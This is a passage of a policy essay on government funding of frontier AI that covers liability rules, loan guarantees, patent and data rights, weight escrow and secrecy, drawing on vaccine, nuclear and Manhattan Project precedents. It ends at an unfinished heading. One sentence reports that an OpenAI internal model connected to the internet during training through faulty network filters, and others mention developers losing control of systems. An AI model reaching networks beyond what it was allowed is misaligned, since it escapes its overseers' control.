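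Public money might still be necessary if training a leading model were about to cost more than any company could raise, as some supporters of a government project have expected. Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests otherwise. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to remarks by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributes this to better algorithms.

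As a rough estimate, performing 10²⁶ operations would take 69 million chip hours and cost about $140 million, assuming a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The 100 million hours a year that European governments are considering for their new laboratory would be enough for this. The estimate excludes salaries, experiments and failed attempts, which can easily cost more than the final run.

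The amount of computing used to train a model is also a poor guide to how good it is. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the usual measure of pretraining does not capture the second stage. By that measure Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost identical, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

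Computing still matters. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, calls it an important foundation for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, and Anthropic would hardly have signed contracts worth up to $807 billion if it thought otherwise. Much of that capacity runs models for paying customers. Anthropic also has an interest in looking efficient to its new shareholders. But McCandlish wants regulators to cover large developers' models starting at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the earlier threshold, and he expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. A company that was only boasting about its efficiency would have little reason to ask for that.

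Cheaper training weakens the case for subsidising the leading developers. It also lets smaller companies develop powerful models, and these companies could not pay for much of the harm they might do.

### When other people bear the harm

A failed AI project, like a failed vaccine, mostly costs its backers money. Outsiders may face more danger from an AI project that works, because criminals could misuse the system or its developers could lose control of it.

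Imagine a project that costs $1 billion, has a 1 in 5 chance of success, and would be worth $10 billion to society if it succeeded. On average society gains

0.2 × $10 billion − $1 billion = $1 billion.

Now add a probability *p* that the project does $200 billion of harm to other people. The average gain becomes

$1 billion − *p* × $200 billion,

which is zero when *p* is 0.5%. Above that, society would be better off without the project, even though it would very probably do no harm at all.

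The developer's calculation is different. If success would earn it $6 billion of the $10 billion, its expected profit is $200 million. If other people bear the harm, it will go ahead whatever *p* is. At a 1% chance of harm, the expected loss to society is $1 billion, but the owners still consider the project a good investment. A government grant towards the cost would make the developer more willing to proceed without making the project safer.

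The 0.5% threshold depends heavily on the benefit. If success were worth $100 billion to society, the average gain before counting harm would be $19 billion, and the threshold would rise to 9.5%. So people who expect enormous benefits from AI can accept quite large risks without being inconsistent. But nobody can measure either the benefit or the risk well. The vaccine economists could count deaths and lost output every month, whereas estimates of *p* for a future AI model are mostly informed guesses.

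### Making developers pay

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm done to others, gives a developer a reason to care about *p*. This incentive covers only losses up to the value of the company, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

Suppose that $300 million of extra safety work would cut the chance of the $200 billion harm in the example from 1% to 0.25%. The work would save society $1.5 billion on average (0.75% of $200 billion), five times its cost. A developer worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the work would save it only $150 million on average, and it would not do the work. A developer worth several hundred billion dollars, and certain to be held responsible, would.

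The US government protected the makers and distributors of COVID-19 vaccines from nearly all lawsuits over injuries. The health secretary did this early in 2020 under the PREP Act of 2005, which allows such protection for emergency medical products. People can sue only over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and they must prove it with unusually strong evidence. Others can apply to a government fund, generally within a year. The fund can cover medical bills and some lost income but not pain and suffering, and it has refused most of the COVID-19 claims it has decided.

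The liability shield made sense for vaccines. The government was asking companies to hurry and then sell hundreds of millions of doses at modest prices, and with so many recipients, even weak lawsuits might have cost more than the profits. The companies still had to satisfy the FDA. American law requires no similar approval for AI models, so a developer with the same protection would have little besides its reputation and conscience to restrain it. A narrower shield might be reasonable where a government asks a company for something it would rather not provide, such as access to an unrestricted biology model for a public laboratory.

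Congress chose a middle course for nuclear power. In the 1950s insurers would not fully cover a large reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy as much private insurance as it can get, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Together, the insurance and contributions come to a little over $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress promises only to consider what else to do for the victims. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

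No American nuclear accident has yet reached the second layer of cover, in which all the reactor operators share the cost. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year the operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. They wanted to avoid stricter regulation, but having to pay for one another's accidents also gave them a reason to do it.

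An AI version might have five developers, each with $500 million of insurance and a duty to pay up to $3 billion towards any member's accident. The table applies the different rules to the invented project, ignoring insurance premiums.

| Rule | Developer pays after $200 billion of harm | Average cost to it at a 1% chance | What it saves by doing the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield like the PREP Act | nothing | nothing | nothing |
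| Pool like Price-Anderson | $3 billion | $30 million | $22.5 million |
| Ordinary liability, company worth $20 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | $150 million |
| Ordinary liability, company worth over $200 billion | $200 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |

The pool gives a large developer much less reason to be careful than ordinary liability would. The developer's contribution would have to exceed $40 billion before the $300 million of safety work paid for itself. For Anthropic, whose shares trade at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, such a cap would be a subsidy.

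Victims might do better under the pool if the developer were small. A start-up worth $1 billion could pay them no more than that, but with the pool they could collect $12.5 billion from its insurer and the other four members even if the start-up paid nothing. Those four would want to know what the start-up was doing, and insurers would charge careless developers more. Another drawback is that rivals who inspect each other learn each other's secrets. Reactor operators mind this less because they rarely compete for customers.

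Ordinary liability is also weaker in practice than the last row suggests. Victims would have to show which model caused the harm and persuade a court to blame its developer for what a criminal did with it. A single government-led project might also remove liability. The Price-Anderson Act makes the Energy Department cover its contractors against claims from nuclear accidents, and AI companies that ran laboratories for the government would probably ask for the same protection.

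### What private money leaves out

Like the extra vaccine factory, the $300 million of safety work is worth far more to society than to the company that would have to pay for it. Real developers face the same choice under competitive pressure. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models connected to the internet during training on 20 September 2026 because of faulty network filters. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and has said the pause made it less competitive.

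Companies pay for some safety work. UA.News reports that Anthropic postponed training its next large model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of engineers to safety and related teams, and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Much of this protects Anthropic's own business, and a company has less reason to pay for work that mainly helps its rivals or the public.

The clearest case for public money is verification tools, which would let one country or company check how another is using its AI chips without learning its secrets. Hardly anyone would buy them today, because they become valuable mainly if governments agree to limit AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that barely 50 people in the world work on them. They propose a partnership between the AI industry, philanthropists and CAISI, the government's AI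 testing centre, to award grants and prizes and pay for hardware on which researchers could test their ideas.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress also want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The centre could use some of its money to buy computing time for companies' safety teams. Large US technology companies plan to spend about $84 million on data centres every 75 minutes in 2026.

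Subsidising a company's safety team, like subsidising its models, may pay for work the company would have funded anyway. Customers want models that follow instructions, so developers already have a commercial reason to fund part of this research. Officials would get more for their money by funding work that companies have little reason to do, such as verification, openly published studies, and defences against threats that AI makes worse. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab fits this description, and protecting model weights does to a lesser degree.

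Research on controlling AI has few clear tests of success, so officials would have to fund it with grants and accept that some would produce nothing. These losses would be small by the industry's standards. In the invented example, spending $300 million on a developer's safety work is worth $1.5 billion to society, while spending the same sum on a model that investors would have funded anyway is worth nothing.

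### Guarantees for AI debt

The companies' requests for public money have mostly been for buildings and chips. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference in November 2025 that a federal guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing" and let the company borrow more. An interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, and she replied "Exactly". Within hours she said OpenAI was not seeking one.

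The Trump administration quickly rejected a federal backstop for AI companies. David Sacks, its AI adviser at the time, promised "no federal bailout for AI" and said that other companies would take the place of any that failed (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that a backstop was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

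Senator Warren was not reassured. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), she pointed out that OpenAI had already asked the White House in writing for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, and for a wider version of a tax credit for chip factories. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it earned. She suspected that the company planned to borrow so much that the government would have to rescue it to protect the economy. Her evidence shows that OpenAI wanted help with its costs, as many industries do, but it does not establish that the company was planning for a rescue.

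A government loan guarantee moves risk to taxpayers without reducing it. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre. Lenders charge 8% because they think it might not repay, but they would accept 5% if the government promised to cover any loss. The guarantee would save the company $300 million a year. If the company has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and selling the data centre would recover half the loan, taxpayers' expected loss is $250 million a year. The guarantee also encourages the company to take a bigger risk, since it would presumably have built something smaller without one.

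Guarantees for many AI companies would be riskier than this average suggests. The companies would tend to fail together, because repaying their loans depends on customers spending far more on AI than they do now. On 4 December 2026, shares in AI companies fell from Seoul to New York after a report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year. Oracle and CoreWeave, which sell computing to OpenAI, fell 9.4% and 12%, according to Infobae. OpenAI has not confirmed the revenue figure, and says its billings to businesses doubled in the third quarter. Four of its computing contracts come to about $710 billion over several years, or 14 times the reported annual revenue.

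The Bank of England had described this danger a week earlier in its *Financial Stability Report*. It called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one place was increasingly likely to spread, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker guarantees the debts of a company that borrows to buy its chips. If the buyer fails, the chipmaker loses a customer and has to pay the buyer's lenders as well.

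The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bond borrowing by financially solid companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their total exposure, including commitments not on their balance sheets, is above $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Recent falls in share prices had caused little damage elsewhere by the time of the report.

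The private money that makes public support unnecessary today could disappear quickly, but that would be a poor reason to guarantee AI companies' debts in advance. If a developer went bankrupt, its data centres and models would still exist, and another company could buy them cheaply. A stronger reason to step in would be to protect banks, pension funds and other businesses caught up in the losses, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank without rescuing an AI company's shareholders. If hospitals or armed forces depended on a failing company's models, some public help might be hard to refuse, but the government could pay to keep the service running and let the owners lose their investment. Announcing this in advance would help, because lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to check whether a data centre will earn back its cost.

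### When the government is the one to pull out

Companies that accept public money also take a risk, because the government may change its mind, as it did with vaccine makers in 2025. In May the Trump administration cancelled $766 million it had awarded to Moderna for a vaccine against pandemic flu, including the H5N1 bird flu, according to Fortune's *Trump administration cancels $766 million contract with Moderna to develop vaccine* (2025). In August HHS announced it was ending 22 messenger RNA projects at BARDA, worth nearly $500 million. That total overstates the commitments the government broke, because it includes proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others that had not yet received an award, and a few late-stage contracts were allowed to finish.

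The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that these vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections like COVID-19 and flu. Protection against catching COVID-19 did fade as the virus changed, but the vaccines cut illness by about 95% in their 2020 trials, and the same president championed them at the time. Better science could not have protected any company from this risk.

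CIDRAP's *Moderna chief* reports that Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said in January 2026 that the company would not invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because it could not earn a return without access to the American market. Fortune (2026) reports that private investment in messenger RNA vaccines fell from more than $500 million in 2023 to $174 million in 2025, and that a company in Texas stopped building a $31 million RNA factory. Some of the fall probably reflects weaker demand since the pandemic. But investors had also seen a government that was funder, buyer and regulator of the same product turn against it in all three roles.

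Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer because it had thousands of others. A verification start-up or a university safety laboratory would have far fewer, if any, so the work that most needs public money would also suffer most if that money stopped. The staff would take other jobs, and a later government could not rebuild the work simply by restoring the funding.

Contracts give companies only partial protection. The US government can normally end one whenever it likes. It must pay for the work done so far, but not the profit the company expected from the rest. Officials could agree to larger cancellation payments or give a laboratory several years' money at the start, but either would make it harder to stop funding a project that was going badly. Spreading the funding among several sources avoids that problem, and the British government is attempting this by asking companies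 and philanthropists to help fund its biosecurity lab.

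## Who owns what public money helps to make

When the US government stops paying for a project, the company or university that did the work usually owns the results, even if taxpayers paid for all of it.

### The Bayh-Dole Act

Until 1980 federal agencies often kept the patents on inventions they had paid for. By the usual count they held about 28,000 and had licensed fewer than 5%. The Bayh-Dole Act, passed that year, lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, which gives them a reason to turn the inventions into products. A presidential memorandum later extended the policy to all federal contractors (Thomas, *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*, 2016). Most recipients of federal money who invent something useful keep the rights, according to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026).

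In return, the government may use the invention anywhere in the world without paying, or have a contractor use it on the government's behalf. It also has a march-in right, which lets it make the owner license the invention to another company, or grant that licence itself if the owner refuses. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) lists four grounds for using this right: the owner is taking too long to put the invention to use, the owner is failing to meet a health or safety need, the owner is failing to meet federal rules on public use, or an exclusive licensee has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States.

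No agency has ever marched in, and agencies have turned down all of the dozen or so requests they have received. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug based on research that the University of California did with federal grants. The drug could cost $178,000 a year without insurance. HHS replied in 2023 that patients could already get the drug, and that the procedure would take too long to be an effective way to lower the price before the patents expired.

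The Act requires owners to make an invention's benefits available "on reasonable terms", and people disagree about whether an unreasonable price breaks that requirement. In December 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed guidance that would let agencies consider price when deciding whether to march in. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported it, mostly because of drug prices. All 52 comments from universities opposed it, and many warned that companies would stop licensing inventions if an agency might later object to their prices. Federal agencies also disagreed, and by December 2025 the guidance had no completion date. Neither side has much evidence about the effects, because no agency has ever marched in.

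The government's march-in power would open few drugs to copying. A company that wants to copy a drug needs permission from the owner of every patent on it, and the government can march in only on patents from work it helped to fund. A study cited by GAO found that 18 of 883 drugs approved between 1985 and 2022 had patents that all came from federally funded work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants the government to get a more direct return on the research it funds. In 2025 he proposed that it claim up to half of the royalties universities earn on patents from that research, according to *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal* (Chan and Tierney, 2026). Joseph Allen, who worked for Senator Birch Bayh when Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, thinks running federal research like a government venture fund would be a serious mistake (Allen, 2026, *Abandoning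 Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*).

A company with plenty of private money can avoid most of the Bayh-Dole Act's requirements, because the Act covers an invention only if someone conceived it, or first made it work, during the funded project. The National Law Review's *Government-Funded Inventions and iEdison* advises companies to develop their most important technology with other money first, then use federal funding for something else.

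### What the vaccine agreements left out

The Bayh-Dole Act does not automatically apply to agreements known as "other transactions", so officials and companies can negotiate its protections away. Between the start of the pandemic and March 2021, agencies committed $12.5 billion through these agreements, according to *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that campaigns on intellectual property, obtained several of the contracts through freedom of information requests. Those in the table are with the health agency BARDA and cover COVID-19 treatments.

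| Agreement | Grounds for march-in | Free licence for the government | Government's rights in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | Four | Yes | Unlimited for most data the company delivers |
| Genentech | Two | Yes, but not for commercial purposes | Unlimited if the government paid for all the work, narrower otherwise |
| Regeneron | Blacked out | Yes, but not for commercial purposes | Depend on who paid; none in privately funded software |
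| Johnson & Johnson | Two; the health ground needs a declared emergency | None | May not share data outside the government without permission |

All three agreements also dropped the words "on reasonable terms". Johnson & Johnson only had to show that an invention was "capable of being utilized", whatever price it charged. A Pentagon agreement with Ology Bioservices excluded the Act altogether. The emergency only partly explains these changes, because BARDA had removed the same words from earlier agreements with AstraZeneca and the Medicines Company.

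Of the contracts KEI examined, only Moderna's with BARDA kept all the Act's protections, according to BioPharma Dive. BARDA had used a standard contract.

Pfizer gave up the least. According to NPR's *Pfizer's Coronavirus Vaccine Supply Contract Excludes Many Taxpayer Protections*, its contract for the first 100 million doses ruled out march-in rights, gave Pfizer all the data and let it keep any new invention as a trade secret. HHS replied that it was paying for doses, not research, so it had no claim on Pfizer's technology. James Love, KEI's director, pointed out that Pfizer would not have needed a clause about new inventions if it was paying for all of them itself. HHS still has the better argument about technology that Pfizer and BioNTech already had, since a customer does not normally acquire a supplier's secrets.

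Bargaining power probably mattered too. Pfizer could have developed its vaccine without the government, so it could refuse almost any condition. Frontier AI developers are now in a similar position. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with them are also other transaction agreements, so the Pentagon has only the rights its officials negotiated.

### Moderna and the National Institutes of Health

Government scientists had worked with Moderna on coronavirus vaccines before the pandemic, and they helped design the COVID-19 vaccine it sold. When Moderna applied for a patent on the vaccine's RNA sequence, it named only its employees as inventors. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted Moderna to add three NIH scientists, Kizzmekia Corbett, Barney Graham and John Mascola. Moderna said that its staff alone had worked out the RNA sequence, while the NIH team had worked on the protein that the sequence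 encodes. Moderna offered the NIH part-ownership of the patent, according to CBS News' *Moderna offers NIH co-ownership of COVID vaccine patent amid dispute with government*.

The dispute was over who could license the sequence as well as who got credit for it. Under US law, each co-owner of a patent can license it without asking the others. As a co-owner, the NIH could have let rival manufacturers use the sequence without using march-in rights or proving that Moderna had done anything wrong.

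Moderna let the application drop in December 2021 to allow more time for talks, according to its *Statement on Intellectual Property* (2021). The company also filed a follow-up application that could revive the claims. The two sides have not announced any agreement on who invented the sequence.

Moderna and the NIH did reach a deal on an earlier invention. NIH scientists had helped to find a way to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and in December 2022 Moderna licensed the patents on it. Moderna paid $400 million, about 1% of its roughly $36 billion in COVID-19 vaccine sales over two years, and agreed to royalties of a few per cent on later sales, according to Fierce Pharma. Moderna's *Commitments and Contingencies* records that the licence also sets a minimum royalty for each year.

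The $400 million paid for an invention that government scientists had helped to make, so Moderna would have owed it even without a government grant or contract. It was not a return on the $954 million that BARDA had spent on developing the vaccine, and it was less than half that amount. *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine* goes further and argues that Moderna did not invent any of the vaccine's three key features on its own: the altered spike protein, the chemically modified RNA, and the fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells.

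The government's purchase contract with Moderna set the price of the doses it ordered but not of later ones. Sarpatwari (2023) told a Senate committee that Moderna then proposed raising the price from $26 to between $110 and $130 a dose. BARDA had kept march-in rights, but no agency used them. Ramachandran (2023) concludes in *If Left Unchecked* that the government should step in earlier, while companies still want its money.

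A march-in might not have produced a cheaper vaccine. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, said that trade secrets and scarce supplies, rather than patents, were holding back other manufacturers. She wrote in an email quoted in The Washington Post's *Moderna halts patent fight over coronavirus vaccine with federal government* (2021) that those manufacturers could not make the vaccine without Moderna's active help. Perrone (2022) also finds that the government's licence and march-in right offered the public little help.

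### Using patents the government did not pay for

The government also has a power over patents that does not depend on who funded the invention. Under section 1498 of the US judicial code, it can allow a contractor to use any American patent. The owner cannot stop the work and can only sue the government for reasonable compensation. Congress extended the law to cover contractors in 1918, after the Supreme Court had allowed a patent owner to sue a company building destroyers for the navy. KEI found references to the rules behind this power in 62 pandemic contracts, according to The Intercept (2022).

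Moderna's purchase contract had a clause to protect it from patent suits. Two companies, Arbutus and Genevant, sued Moderna over the fatty particles in its vaccine, and a federal judge decided that the clause covered only the 6 million or so doses that went to federal employees. He held that the other 494 million were for the public, not "for the Government". In its *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice asks the appeals court to reverse the ruling, warning that contractors may stay away or charge more if the government cannot protect them. Moderna has meanwhile settled for $950 million and will owe up to $1.3 billion more if it loses the appeal, according to ip fray's *Moderna appeals to save $1.3 billion patent dispute payout* (2026).

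### Giving the results away or sharing them

The Human Genome Project avoided most of these arguments by publishing its results. In February 1996 the leaders of its laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post every stretch of human DNA longer than about 1,000 letters in a public database, preferably within 24 hours, without first seeking patents on it. The agreement stopped laboratories from holding back data until they had published their own papers.

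Celera, the project's private rival, started in 1998 and planned to sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million, a tenth of the public project's budget. It also planned to sell subscriptions to its database and patent a few hundred genes. Celera could download the public data every day and combine them with its own, but the public laboratories could not use Celera's data in the same way. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. By 2003 the public project had produced a nearly complete sequence that anyone could use for free, and Celera later stopped selling subscriptions and released its data.

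The economist Heidi Williams found that genes Celera had held privately, even for only a year or two, later received 20% to 30% less research and product development than similar genes that had been public from the start. This is good evidence that the restrictions slowed science, although competition from Celera probably also sped up the public project.

SEMATECH, the chip consortium that the Pentagon helped to fund, shared its results only with those who paid for them. Member companies sent engineers to work at its laboratory in Texas, and the engineers took home what they had learned. The members had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but none wanted to show competitors its best ones, so the consortium instead paid suppliers to improve the machines that all the members bought.

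The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that members of the Sematech consortium spent about $300 million a year less on research than they otherwise would have, which suggests they stopped duplicating one another's work. Government funding ended in 1996 at the consortium's request.

The law behind SEMATECH's public funding gave the Pentagon more than a patent licence. The Pentagon could use the consortium's trade secrets and technical data as a member company could, and pass them on to defence contractors. But SEMATECH's own trade secrets were only a small part of what its members knew, and the law gave the Pentagon no claim on the rest.

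### Why patents matter less in AI

Most of an AI developer's value lies in its model weights, training methods, data and staff, and it keeps most of this secret. Many other companies do the same. GAO cites an estimate that only half of the firms that do research patent their innovations. Some firms avoid patenting their most important innovations because patents expire.

AI companies have further reasons for secrecy. A patent makes the method public, and a company can hardly tell whether competitors are using that method inside their own data centres. Google patented the transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, in 2019. Its competitors have built their businesses on the same design, and Google is not known to have sued any of them over it.

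A patent licence to a training method would let an agency use the method, but the agency would still need the data, thousands of chips and people who knew how to make it work. The weights are a long list of numbers that a computer produced and probably could not be patented, so a march-in right would not cover them. Section 1498 protects a contractor that copies an invention, but it does not oblige the owner to reveal a secret either.

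A march-in may also be too slow for AI. HHS thought it would take too long for a drug with years left on its patents, and a leading AI model may be out of date within a year.

Staff are the hardest part to put in a contract because a company does not own its engineers and they can leave, but a government can ask to borrow them. Biddle reported that OpenAI, in its amended Pentagon agreement, promised to place engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use its system. The Pentagon may learn a good deal from them, but it would have to learn enough to manage after they left.

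### What a contract could secure

Since patent rights give a government so little, it would need to negotiate for the things it can use. The usual starting point is data rights, the terms on what it may do with the data and software made under an agreement. These often depend on who paid for the work. Under Regeneron's agreement, for example, the government got no rights in privately funded software. A similar clause would give it no rights in a model a company had already trained with its own money, even if the government paid for every later improvement.

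The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for much of the US government, has been trying to write standard terms for AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, appeared in March 2026. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the government would own any model a contractor fine-tuned for it under that draft, and the contractor would keep only the base model. The government could also use the system for any lawful purpose during the contract.

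After complaints from the industry, GSA published a weaker version in June. Contractors still keep their base models, and the government may use the system only for the purposes of the contract. Contractors do not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Both drafts forbid contractors from training their models on the government's data. The government would still own custom developments, according to PubK.

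Owning a fine-tuned model may be less useful than it sounds. Engineers often fine-tune a model by training a small additional file that adjusts the base model's behaviour. An agency could own that file outright but be unable to use it without the base model. If the engineers instead change the base model's own weights, the result contains nearly everything the company wants to protect, so the company will be reluctant to hand it over.

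A government that cannot get the weights could still secure access on agreed pricing terms. It could ask never to pay more than the lowest price the company charges any other customer. A fixed price per use would be a mistake, because AI services tend to get cheaper and the government could soon be paying more than everyone else. Moderna's price rise shows why the lowest-price promise should outlast the first order. The contract should also require long notice before the company withdraws a model, so that hospitals and laboratories have time to replace it. Neither term would help if the government itself had switched the model off, as happened in effect with Anthropic's two models in June 2026.

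Escrow would protect a government against losing its supplier. The company would deposit a copy of the weights with an independent agent, who would release it only in circumstances listed in the contract, such as bankruptcy or the company's refusal to keep the service running. Software buyers have made similar arrangements for source code for decades. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary disk. The government would also need the software that runs the model, suitable computers, and staff who had practised using them. The company would have to deposit every new version, and the agent should check each deposit by asking the stored copy and the live service the same questions.

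The main objection is that a second copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If the weights are worth $10 billion to the company and the second copy adds a 1% chance of theft each year, the company would want at least $100 million a year in compensation, half the ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. Encryption could reduce the risk, because if the agency stored an encrypted copy and the agent held the key, a thief would have to steal from both. But a government that provides a tiny share of a company's revenue is unlikely to get such a clause. It has a much better chance with a start-up that depends on public computing.

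A public funder could require a laboratory to publish safety tests, methods for detecting misuse and studies of how models fail, perhaps with a short delay for security problems. It should be more careful about requiring publication of a powerful model's weights, because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded copies. Publishing also helps competitors that publish nothing, as Celera showed. A licence could require users to share whatever they build on the results, but this would put off companies that might have turned the results into products.

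Few current AI partnerships have published terms like these. Biddle's account of the Pentagon's heavily redacted agreements does not cover who owns the prototypes or the models trained on military data. The European Commission has said more about EUROPA, whose consortium will make its model openly available. The order that created the Genesis Mission called for rules on ownership and trade secrets, including for discoveries from experiments run by AI.

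The European Future AI Initiative launched without licences for its results or models, according to Libnanews. Investors in any companies it spins off will probably want some results kept private. The seven governments could settle the licences before they commit any computing time.

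## How much of a partnership can be kept secret

The public can judge what a government negotiates about ownership and price only if it knows the terms. Biddle had to sue to see the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, and officials blacked out much of what they handed over. Governments classify information and companies keep trade secrets, so their agreements often go unpublished. Different rules govern each kind of secrecy.

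### Classification, trade secrets and unpublished terms

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only under four conditions, which FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* lists. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The information must belong to one of the order's categories, such as weapons or intelligence. And the official must expect its release to damage national security. Officials are not supposed to classify anything when they have significant doubt about the need.

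A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers normally doesn't meet the ownership condition, but a version it trains for the Pentagon on military data would. Government money can therefore make AI development more secretive, even if nobody intends that.

A stricter rule applies to nuclear weapons data. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about how to design or make a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* uses the phrase "born classified" for the same treatment of atomic information inside the Manhattan Project. In 1979 the government used the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a journalist who had never had access to classified documents. A judge blocked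 the article for about six months, until others published similar material and the government dropped the case. The appeals court never ruled on whether the government could use the law to silence a private citizen.

This law already affects AI companies. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, has tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A company tester without clearance could not legally see the data needed to check the answers.

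Congress could declare some AI methods secret from birth, as it did with nuclear weapons data in 1946. But the government then employed or paid most of the people who knew how to build an atomic bomb, whereas thousands of people at private companies in several countries now know how to train a large model. Officials also have a milder power to order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, as they briefly did in 1978 with a Wisconsin computer scientist who had designed a cipher machine. The House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examines this power alongside controls on nuclear data and cryptography. AI developers rarely try to patent their most valuable methods, so it would cover little of what they know.

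A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The company decides what to keep secret, does not have to register it, and can keep it secret forever. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. Until 2019, courts usually asked whether releasing business information would cause a company substantial competitive harm. That year the Supreme Court ruled that it was enough for the company to treat the information as private in practice, which is much easier to show. The Act also covers only records that agencies hold, so nobody can use it to request documents that a developer has never given the government.

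Agencies and companies often leave contract terms unpublished without any finding that they are sensitive, as with the Pentagon's agreements with eight technology companies in May 2026. Someone who wants the terms must file a request, wait, and perhaps sue, and the company can then argue that its prices are confidential. This is the least justified of the three kinds of secrecy, because knowing what the Pentagon pays for a model doesn't help anyone steal it.

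### The Manhattan Project and Senator Truman

General Groves let most workers on the Manhattan Project know only what their own jobs required. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women adjusted dials on machines that separated uranium, and most found out what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked against Germany. German physicists in British custody at first refused to believe that the Americans had built a bomb. It worked less well against the Soviet Union, which had a spy, Klaus Fuchs, inside Los Alamos.

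Secrecy also made work on the Manhattan Project more dangerous. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Nobody had warned them, because the explanation would have revealed the plant's purpose. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger. He later recalled that secrecy had also slowed the calculations for the bomb. The young technicians doing them solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the work was for, and nine problems in the three months after their managers told them. They had also found better methods by then, so secrecy accounts for only part of the difference.

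Congress funded the Manhattan Project without examining it. In 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few leaders of each house about the bomb, and they got the funding approved without explaining it to their colleagues.

As a senator, Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in war production and was reputed to have saved billions of dollars. In June 1943 his investigators came across the enormous plant at Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned to tell him it was part of a secret project, and Truman called off the inquiry before Stimson had finished explaining. In March 1944, after more complaints of waste, Truman asked whether an army officer attached to his committee could inspect the site. Stimson refused, and in his diary called Truman a nuisance. Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and received his first full briefing on the bomb 13 days later.

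Stimson had some reason to be careful. A month after that telephone call, Truman wrote to a friend that Hanford would make a secret weapon with a terrific explosion. No one can say how much the committee would have saved, either. Groves built parallel plants in case one method failed, and investigators who didn't know the purpose might have mistaken them for waste.

But the lack of oversight also worried people inside the government. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that the project had cost almost $2 billion and might produce nothing. He suggested that a few outside scientists review it. Stimson persuaded Roosevelt that this was unnecessary. Because the bomb worked, nobody had to ask who should have stopped the project if it was failing.

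### What the public could see of the vaccines

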